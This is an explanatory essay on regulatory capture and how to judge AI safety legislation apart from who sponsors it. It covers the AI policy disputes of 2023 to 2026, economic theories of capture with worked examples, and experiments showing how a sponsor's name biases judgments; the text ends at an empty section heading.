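# Regulatory capture and how to judge AI safety rules whoever proposes them

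## What regulatory capture means and why AI rules are judged by their sponsors

Regulatory capture happens when an industry deliberately steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. A common textbook example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that from 1938 decided which airlines could fly which routes and in forty years admitted no new trunk carrier (a large long-distance airline). George Stigler's 1971 article gave economists a formal theory of capture. Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have asked governments to regulate them, and critics often call this regulatory capture, saying the companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. When a company fights a rule instead, other critics take the resistance as a sign that the rule must be worth having. Both groups of critics judge a rule by its sponsor, meaning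 whoever drafts, proposes, funds or publicly champions it.

The public interest is the combined interest of everyone a rule affects, including people who have no lobbyist. Kitchen inspections serve the public interest if diners gain more in avoided illness than restaurants lose in time and money. Rent seeking means spending resources to win a transfer or privilege from government rather than to produce something, as when taxi owners lobby a city to cap the number of taxis.

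A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify these companies by a threshold, a level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosure, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state law. One 2025 proposal would have blocked state regulation of AI for a decade (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Floor preemption overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

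### Too much regulation, too little, or the wrong kind

Capture can push regulation in either direction. Established firms may want more regulation than the public needs if the extra rules keep rivals out, as in the airline case. They may also want less. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, cites bank regulators as a case of capture that weakened the rules.

Rules may also be strict in the wrong places. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, described this risk to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He feared something like greenwashing, in which the government appears to act without making the technology safer, while the burden still shuts out small companies.

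Supporters and opponents of the same bill can therefore both allege capture, and both can be right. Suppose a bill requires AI developers to commission outside audits. An opponent may say that this favors large companies, because an audit costs a startup about as much as it costs a giant. Someone who wants a stronger law may say that the developer will choose and pay a friendly auditor, and that the audit will replace a government inspection. These complaints concern different clauses, so a redraft could fix either one without affecting the other.

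### The charge against AI companies since 2023

The dispute over AI began in earnest at that hearing, on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to the senators an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He thought a threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents.

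Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that regulators should leave room for startups and for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify. Large companies disagreed about whether a new agency was needed, and Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for one. Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting injured people sue instead.

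Many AI researchers saw the licensing proposal as anti-competitive, according to Vice, where Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech warned that OpenAI and Google could use it to slow competitors that lacked the money or lawyers to comply. Techdirt expressed the same suspicion in an article titled *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. The economist Joshua Gans argued that a startup looking for funding would face the risk and delay of getting a licence under criteria that established firms had influenced. Investors would then expect a smaller return, and fewer firms would enter the market. Econlib made the same point in terms of rent seeking, arguing that a company can protect its margins through relentless innovation, which is expensive, or by having the government limit the number of its competitors.

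By the end of the year the charge had prominent backers. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had warned of a cartel of AI vendors with the government's blessing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, according to Futurism. Both accusers had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm funds startups and Meta was giving its models away in competition with companies that sold theirs. Anyone who trusts Altman's proposal less because of his stake in it has to trust the accusation less too, and by a similar amount.

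On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he was answering a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic had been the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, and it had repeatedly opposed the ten-year block on state rules. A week later Amodei published a long statement disputing what he called inaccurate claims about the company's positions, and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful applications and minimise harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". In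 Nolan's account, much of the quarrel was about character and political allegiance, with little about what SB 53 required.

In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as converging on regulation, and noted that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process. Mark Zuckerberg, who stood to benefit from social media rules, made a similar point about them in 2018. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls him saying that a company as large as Facebook "just has the resources" to comply, while a smaller one might struggle.

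The exchange of August 2026 got closer to the substance. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic flatly denied it, and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of capture. Amodei answered that whether regulation helps large firms "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a set level of revenue or training spending. Sacks replied that an agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that it would handicap the United States against China.

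These arguments are better than those of 2025 because readers can check them. They can look for an exemption in the text, and they can estimate the length of a queue from the number of models that need approval and the number of examiners. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, added that large restaurant chains probably do find food-safety rules easier to comply with, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. This comparison shows that rules which favour big firms can leave plenty of competition, but not that they would do so in frontier AI, where computing costs already keep the field small.

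Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development with outside evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and said that METR, an evaluator Amodei had named, was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. The quotation comes from a Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says that Anthropic's own model Claude wrote nearly all of it, so the column is a poor source for anything beyond the accusation itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made a similar case in October.

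Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, claimed that no industry had ever asked for regulation. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) countered with the example of nineteenth-century railroads, which used federal regulation to guarantee their profits. That example refutes Emanuel's claim, and it shows that an industry's request for regulation doesn't prove it is acting in the public interest.

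The charge of regulatory capture was still being made in December 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The next day, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) replied that the evaluators would come from a network tied to Anthropic by funding and marriage. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. Federal proposals already in circulation include the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill by Anthropic.

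### The opposite complaint

Other critics think the industry captures policy mainly by preventing rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the close of the 2023 hearing that industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule on offer. He considered Altman and the other witnesses an exception. When Altman returned to the Senate two years later, Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The 2025 preemption attempt fits the complaint even better, since it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Amodei himself makes that objection in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

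Voluntary schemes draw the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

Capture that prevents a law is harder to prove than capture that produces one, because legislatures fail to act for many reasons, most of which don't require lobbying. A company's opposition also doesn't show that a rule is good, since companies oppose rules that would cost them money whether or not those rules protect anyone.

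### Three questions in one

Most of these exchanges run three questions together. Is the sponsor self-interested? Did the industry capture the process? Is the rule good?

People who take a position on AI rules nearly always have some self-interest. Anthropic would gain from some rules and lose from others, as would Meta, investors in startups, and a researcher who proposes audits and hopes to work as an auditor. But you can't judge a rule by this self-interest alone. Suppose a national restaurant chain lobbies for regular kitchen inspections, knowing that small cafés will find them harder to bear. The rule is good even though the motive is selfish. The chain then lobbies for a minimum kitchen size that only its own branches meet, which keeps cafés out and makes no meal safer. A doctor with no stake in any restaurant rightly campaigns for cooks to wash their hands, then campaigns against wooden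 chopping boards because of a false theory about bacteria. Someone who knew only the motives could not tell the good rules from the bad. The chain's motive is still a reason to check first whom each rule would exclude.

Whether the industry captured the process is a historical question about who wrote which clause, who met whom, and what changed in the draft afterwards. Capture by definition moves a rule away from the public interest, so finding it shows that the rule is worse than an uncaptured process would have made it. But a weakened audit requirement may still be better than the baseline, meaning the law and conduct that would exist without it. Even without industry influence, officials can write a bad rule out of ignorance.

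The debate over Altman's licensing proposal shows that a rule's merits can be judged separately from its sponsor's motives. In 2023 people argued over his sincerity. Marcus, sitting next to him, vouched for it, and Altman told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, but Techdirt called the proposal self-serving. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) did not need to settle that dispute to assess the proposal. It judged licences impractical and anti-competitive, but kept the idea of technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. Altman's emphasis shifted in 2025, but this did not change the merits of a licensing agency.

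Accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In May 2026 two former White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, proposed in the *New York Times* that Congress mandate independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* used the disclosure that Buchanan advises Anthropic to treat the article as, in effect, a company memo. The reply also makes two serious arguments, that audits impose fixed costs which a team of seven engineers cannot afford, and that few qualified auditors exist outside the companies and the institutions they fund. Both would need an answer even if Anthropic had never heard of the proposal, and Buchanan's advisory role strengthens neither. A reader who favours a bill because OpenAI lobbied against it commits the same fallacy.

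Origin does matter where outsiders have to take somebody's word. If a company states what compliance would cost it, or how dangerous its unreleased model is, few people can check, and the company's interest is then a reason to discount the statement. The sponsor therefore has a place in the assessment, after the work that can proceed without it:

1. Read the text without its sponsor's name (a sponsor-blind assessment) and set down what it requires, and of whom.
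2. Work out whether it would reduce harm, measured against the baseline.
3. Work out who gains and who pays.
4. Check who writes the detailed standards, who audits compliance, who pays the auditors and who can intervene.
5. Trace how the industry shaped the text.
6. Ask what the sponsor's support or opposition adds to all this.

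## What theories of capture predict and where they fail

Economists mostly explain capture through public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do in economics. On that assumption, officials serve the public only when doing so benefits them, and a theory of capture has to explain why serving an industry would benefit them more. The main theories explain this differently and make different predictions, which economists and historians can check against half a century of regulation and deregulation.

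### Why industries organise and the public does not

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a law that helps an industry helps every firm in it, including firms that did nothing to get it passed, so each firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying. Whether anyone pays depends on how much a single firm stands to gain. A firm will lobby even without help if FV is greater than C, where V is the law's value to the whole group, F is the fraction of that value the firm would receive, and C is the cost of lobbying.

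Suppose a sugar tariff is worth $100 million to growers, costs 100 million consumers $2 each, and takes $5 million of lobbying to win. A grower with a tenth of the crop gains $10 million, so it would willingly pay for all the lobbying itself. The consumers lose $200 million in total, but none of them would spend more than $2 to stop the tariff.

Olson predicted that small groups with large stakes organise and that large groups with small stakes do not, unless they can offer members something besides the law they lobby for, such as the journals and insurance a medical association provides. The prediction fits farm lobbies and trade associations well. It is less accurate for the environmental and consumer groups that grew from the late 1960s, whose donors got little in return except support for a cause.

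### Stigler's market for regulation

Olson explained who would lobby. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) describes how industries obtain favorable regulation from political parties by supplying the votes and resources that parties need. Voters seldom interfere, because learning about any one policy takes more effort than the harm it does them would justify. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, with exceptions such as the heavy taxes on whiskey.

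An industry can ask the state for cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Cash attracts newcomers who then claim a share, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned that the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery. Trucking also fits his prediction, since the number of federally licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the freight they carried grew immensely.

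Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He expected higher limits in states with many farm trucks, and in states where the average rail journey was long and trucks competed less with trains. He also included the share of highways with a good surface, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. For four-wheel trucks, all three variables worked as he expected and together accounted for half the variation among the 48 states. Each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the variables accounted for only a quarter of the variation. Stigler called all three significant, but in his table the t-value for road quality is 1.15 for six-wheel trucks, below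 the usual threshold for significance of about 2.

The road-quality result for four-wheel trucks fits Stigler's theory, but it also fits the view that states were protecting their roads. The clearest sign of the railroads' influence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. This supports Stigler's broader claim that organised interests get the rules they want, but it shows one industry shaping the rules for another rather than truckers capturing their own regulator.

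His test on occupational licensing is weaker. He looked up the year each state first licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. He expected earlier dates where the occupation made up more of the workforce and where more of its members worked in large cities, which makes them easier to organise. He counted nine of 22 coefficients as significant, all with the expected sign, but two of the nine have t-values below 2. The two variables explained less than 1 per cent of the variation for embalmers. Some of the data were also poor. He used the number of barbers in 1930, when 14 states had already been licensing them for at least twenty years.

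Stigler also found that licensed professions earned more on average than unlicensed ones, $8,741 against $5,768. He took higher incomes as a sign of the political power that wins a licence. But a licence also raises incomes by keeping people out of the profession, and he assumed the gap had existed before licensing.

Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) considers the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available but finds significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

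Stigler argues that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. An industry can therefore capture a rule without its biggest members getting the best terms, which complicates the usual complaint that AI rules favour the largest companies.

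### Why politicians split the gains

In Stigler's account a single group wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed why a politician would normally give something to the losers too. Let p be the price of a product and π the industry's profit. The politician's support, M(p, π), falls when the price rises, because consumers mind, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful. Profit itself depends on price and cost, so π = f(p, c). The politician picks the price that gives the most support, and at that price

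M_π = −M_p / f_p

Each subscript marks the effect of a small increase in that variable. M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, −M_p is the support that a one-dollar price cut brings, and f_p is the profit that the cut costs. In words, the last dollar of profit brings as much support as a price cut that would reduce profit by a dollar.

The condition can hold only if f_p is positive, meaning a higher price would still increase profit. Raising the price above the monopoly level would not increase profit, so the regulated price must be below the monopoly price. It stays above the competitive price as long as the first dollars of profit gain the politician more support than the higher price loses.

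Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would push the price to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. If the politician gains one unit of support for each dollar of profit and loses 40 for each dollar added to the price, support is highest at a price of $40. Raising the price from $40 to $41 adds only $39 of profit, so the politician would gain 39 units of support and lose 40.

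Because nobody can observe M directly, Peltzman's model can't be used to predict where between the two limits a price will settle, and he set that question aside. He predicted that regulation would shift towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in good times. He also expected politicians to be keenest to regulate industries that are either monopolies or highly competitive, because moving the price gains them most there. Railroads and telephones fit this prediction, as do taxis and barbers. Peltzman admitted that it doesn't explain why governments left so many competitive shops and factories unregulated.

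The evidence on electricity rates fits his theory better than a simple theory of capture. Stigler and Claire Friedland had estimated that state regulation made no difference to rates in 1912 but lowered them by about 10 per cent in 1937. Stigler at first thought regulation was mostly ineffective, but according to Chicago Booth, he gave up that view as evidence accumulated. It is difficult to explain why a regulator would lower prices if the industry controls the regulator, and easier if consumers also have votes.

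### Paying for influence and hiding information

Gordon Tullock, one of the founders of public choice, asked how much rivals would spend to win a government favour. In the contest he published in 1980, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x while the others together spend Y expects to gain Vx/(x + Y) − x. It stops when one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Since the rivals are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

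x = V(n − 1)/n²

Tullock argued that a privilege costs society more than the higher prices it causes, because people also spend resources competing for it. In his model, if two firms compete for an exclusive licence worth $100 million, each spends $25 million and expects to come out $25 million ahead. Together they spend half the value of the licence. With ten firms, each spends $9 million, for a total of $90 million.

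The formula predicts actual spending badly. Tullock noticed how little American interest groups spend compared with the value of the favours at stake. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder concluded in 2003 that people give to campaigns mostly as a form of political participation, with little thought of a return. Favours may be cheap because many politicians can supply them, or money may buy less than critics suppose. In either case, a company's lobbying budget is a poor measure of capture.

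A firm may want to capture an agency because of the information the agency holds. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature, an agency and a firm, in which the agency may learn things about the firm that the legislature does not know. Suppose a firm can run a service for either $80 million or $100 million a year. The legislature doesn't know which, so it pays $100 million to be sure of getting the service, and a low-cost firm keeps $20 million. An agency that discovered and reported the true cost could save the public that money. A low-cost firm would therefore pay up to $20 million for the agency's silence, perhaps in the form of future jobs.

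The legislature can reward the agency for reporting what it finds. It can also make the agency's silence less valuable to the firm, for example by reimbursing the firm's actual costs, though a firm with all its costs covered has little reason to reduce them. Laffont and Tirole predicted that legislatures worried about capture would accept this waste and give regulated firms weaker incentives to cut costs.

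*The politics of government decision-making* also finds that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. In the model, an agency can suppress evidence but cannot invent it, so a firm that wants a fact hidden has an advantage over consumers who need it known. The working-paper summary therefore rejects the idea that regulation goes to whoever would pay most for it. The theory predicts more capture where outsiders cannot check what an agency knows, and less where several independent bodies can find out the same thing.

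### What bootleggers and Baptists bring to each other

These theories mostly leave out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle wrote about such people when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. His best-known example is the laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to shut. Without having to meet the bootleggers, the Baptists gave the laws a public justification that bootleggers could never have offered. The bootleggers had money at stake and a reason to help sympathetic politicians.

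Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) also describes how London weavers in the thirteenth century got a clause into Magna Carta that set standards for all cloth woven in the realm, and how airline executives after deregulation missed the uniform prices that had protected them. Yandle says industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, from technological change and from losses that threaten profits and jobs, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025).

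Yandle made the prediction more definite in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), which argued that social regulation lasts when both moral campaigners and profit-seeking groups demand it. The profit-seekers also affect the form a rule takes. Bootleggers grew richer from Sunday laws that closed the legal shops, but a law that punished drinking would have ruined them. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a modern example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations. Producers of high-sulphur eastern coal helped them secure a law that in effect made new plants install scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal, which removed the eastern producers' main disadvantage.

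The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is easy to apply but hard to refute, because almost every rule makes money for somebody and a critic can almost always find a bootlegger. A proper test would compare how long rules last when they have only moral support and when they have both moral and financial support. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 article also leaves out ordinary voters.

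The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps identify possible alliances, but it does not show whether the advocates are right about the danger.

### Deregulation and the search for better evidence

Capture theory implies that an industry that controls its regulation should be able to keep it. Yet Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large carriers opposed this, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. In 1980 Congress opened interstate trucking to more competition over the objections of the trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk attributed deregulation to economists who had criticised the old system for years, politicians looking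 for a popular way to fight inflation, and regulators such as Alfred Kahn at the Civil Aeronautics Board, who started to loosen the rules before Congress acted.

Defenders of the economic theory explain airline deregulation by arguing that carriers had less profit left to defend by the late 1970s. Carriers that could not compete on price had competed by scheduling more flights, and half-empty planes consumed much of the profit that regulation was supposed to protect. This explanation is less convincing for trucking, where operating licences still sold for large sums until Congress made them nearly worthless. Defenders also offered it only after the fact, and nothing in Stigler's 1971 article would have led a reader at the time to expect either reform.

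Environmental and safety regulation is another problem for the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's later view that capture fits trucking and occupational licensing, but that social regulation of this kind was already multiplying when Stigler wrote. Many of these rules imposed heavy costs on industries that fought them. The post also suggests that capture is more likely where an agency sets prices and decides who may enter a market. If so, AI licensing would be more prone to capture than a duty to publish test results.

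In his 2006 review of research on capture, Ernesto Dal Bó found little good evidence about causes. An industry with favourable rules may have lobbied for them, or may have had a good case. Critics often point to officials who later take jobs in the industry, but a regulator who wants such a job could go easy on firms or impress them by being formidable. Comparisons between institutions provide better evidence. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in 2003 that US states which elect their utility regulators have lower household electricity prices than states which appoint them. This suggests that voters' attention limits what an industry can get, though states that elect regulators may differ in other ways.

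Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to make the charge of capture more precise in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They defined capture by the industry's intent and action, and graded it by the harm it does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Carpenter added the term "corrosive capture" for when firms weaken regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors.

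Someone who alleges capture must, on their standard, do three things:

1. Set out what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly done so.

Stigler's regressions on truck weight limits would not meet this standard. They match the limits to the railroads' interests but do not establish what limits the public needed, and he considered the railroads' involvement beyond dispute only in Texas and Louisiana. Some real capture will also fail the standard, because it is demanding and lobbyists don't always leave records.

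In the same book the historian William Novak criticised the history behind the theory. He argued that Americans had worried about private interests corrupting public bodies since the founding of the republic, though capture theorists often write as if they had discovered the problem. Reformers around 1900, he wrote, set up regulatory commissions partly because railroads and utilities already had too much power over legislatures and city councils. His argument suggests comparing an agency with what would happen without it, when the industry would still have its lobbyists and its influence over the legislature. It doesn't show that any particular agency is free of capture.

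### Meat inspection in 1906

Large firms favoured the US Meat Inspection Act of 1906, at least in part, and it also served a public purpose. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, and two investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of Sinclair's account. Under the act, federal inspectors examined animals before and after slaughter and enforced sanitary standards in plants that sold meat across state lines.

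Historians disagree about the meatpackers' part in the 1906 meat inspection law. Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argued that the big companies had wanted federal inspection since European governments restricted American pork in the 1880s, and that they welcomed rules that would burden smaller competitors. James Harvey Young's *Pure Food* (1989) puts more weight on the scandal and on the packers' resistance to the bill. Both accounts have support in the record, because the packers wanted a government stamp to restore confidence in their meat but disliked several of its terms. Senator Albert Beveridge had proposed that packers pay for the inspections and put dates on canned meat. After the packers lobbied the House, Congress dropped the dating requirement and had taxpayers cover the cost of inspection, at $3 million a year.

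The missing dates come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Buyers would have benefited from knowing how old a can was, the packers worked to remove the requirement, and Congress removed it. The change in funding is a less clear case, because it also spared small packers the fees. The act as a whole is at worst a case of weak capture, since buyers got inspections that the market had not provided. It is uncertain how much the inspections improved buyers' health, because inspectors relied mainly on sight, touch and smell and could not detect bacteria. Kolko's point about small competitors also needs qualifying, because the smallest rivals avoided the costs of the federal system. Plants that sold only within their own state were outside it until 1967.

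### Whether AI makes capture more likely

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because AI is technically complex, the stakes are high, and power is concentrated in a few large companies. Metcalf expects captured rules to protect established firms and harm both small developers and the public, and considers existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate. The older theories of capture support some parts of this argument better than others.

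Olson's theory supports the point about concentration. A handful of frontier developers would each receive a large share of the gains from a favourable rule, so each has reason to lobby for it. But these companies often want different rules. Only one major laboratory backed SB 53, and the investors and open-model companies on the other side were also few and rich. This looks more like Tullock's contest than like one industry seeking a rule its members agree on. Olson would expect the general public and startups not yet founded to be missing from that contest.

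The argument from complexity is stronger, and Laffont and Tirole explain why. A developer knows far more than any agency about what its unreleased models can do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that agencies short of expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance, and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. But a company that hides how dangerous its model is will usually end up with a rule that is too weak, whereas Metcalf worries mostly about rules that shut out competitors. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and nine mentioned information management. These are expert opinions, not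 observed cases, but they suggest that Metcalf's definition, in which the powerful use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, leaves out much of what people fear.

High stakes could make capture more or less likely. Surveys that Metcalf cites put public support for AI regulation between 62 and 79 per cent, and a company that wants a self-serving rule can hide behind that support, as Yandle's bootleggers did. But in Peltzman's model, politicians give more to voters who care more, and Besley and Coate's results suggest that voters' attention restrains an industry. Attention is probably greatest while Congress debates a bill and weakest when officials write the technical standards afterwards, so the risk of capture may be greater when the standards are written.

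A captured AI rule could be worse than no rule. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) modeled one company that develops a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed safety minimum for the second company, the first can spend less on safety and rely on the second to make up the difference, and the final product can end up less safe than without the law. Better-designed requirements improved safety and left both companies better off. The analysis doesn't include lobbyists, so it can't be used to estimate how often capture would produce the harmful version. It does show why reviewers should look for clauses that place a safety duty on the companies adapting a model and leave its original developer free to do less.

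## Reading the rule without its sponsor's name

A clause like that is easy to miss, and readers who know who proposed a bill may misjudge even the clauses they notice. Psychologists have measured this effect by showing people the same policy while naming different supporters.

### How a name changes the verdict

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and firm views on welfare, and gave them what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and cut families off after a year and a half. In half the reports, 95 per cent of House Democrats supported the plan, and in the other half, 95 per cent of House Republicans did.

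Cohen analysed the answers of 72 students, who rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals rated it 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when they didn't. Whether the plan was lavish or harsh made no significant difference to either group's responses.

In a second experiment with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label could tell the two plans apart and preferred the generous one to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. With labels, the harsh plan scored 5.00 when Democrats backed it and the generous plan 3.20 when Republicans did. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the rest. A third experiment, in which 31 conservatives compared the two plans side by side, found the same reversal. Those who saw party labels said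 they had read as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The fourth study traced the labels' effect to the students' assumptions about what the plan would do and which values it served.

The students also denied that their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the details of the plan at 5.71 out of 7 as a cause of their opinion, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. An assessor who promises to disregard the sponsor may therefore wrongly believe they have done so.

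A sponsor's name can hurt a proposal as well as help it. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish doves did not. The name's effect depended on what the reader already thought of the supposed author, so if a panel's members share one opinion of a company, averaging their scores will not cancel out their errors.

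Professional training may not prevent this. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American internists summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs, varying each trial's quality and stated funding. The doctors recognised the better trials. But when a summary named a drug company as the funder, their odds of giving a higher rating for rigour were 37 per cent lower than when it named no funder. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug were about half those for an equally good trial funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

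Two later experiments did not find this effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners one real trial summary each. The doctors' confidence was 0.4 points out of 10 lower when the summary disclosed the funder and the authors' financial interests (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 lower to 0.4 higher). The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a trial of an invented antipsychotic. On average, they rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10 when industry funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not.

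The difference may come from how much attention the doctors paid to funding. The American doctors knew the experiment was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), and each saw several summaries. The French and Dutch doctors saw one summary and did not know the experiment's purpose. Public arguments about AI bills are closer to the American experiment, because readers often hear which company is behind a bill before they hear anything else about it.

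### When people weigh the content

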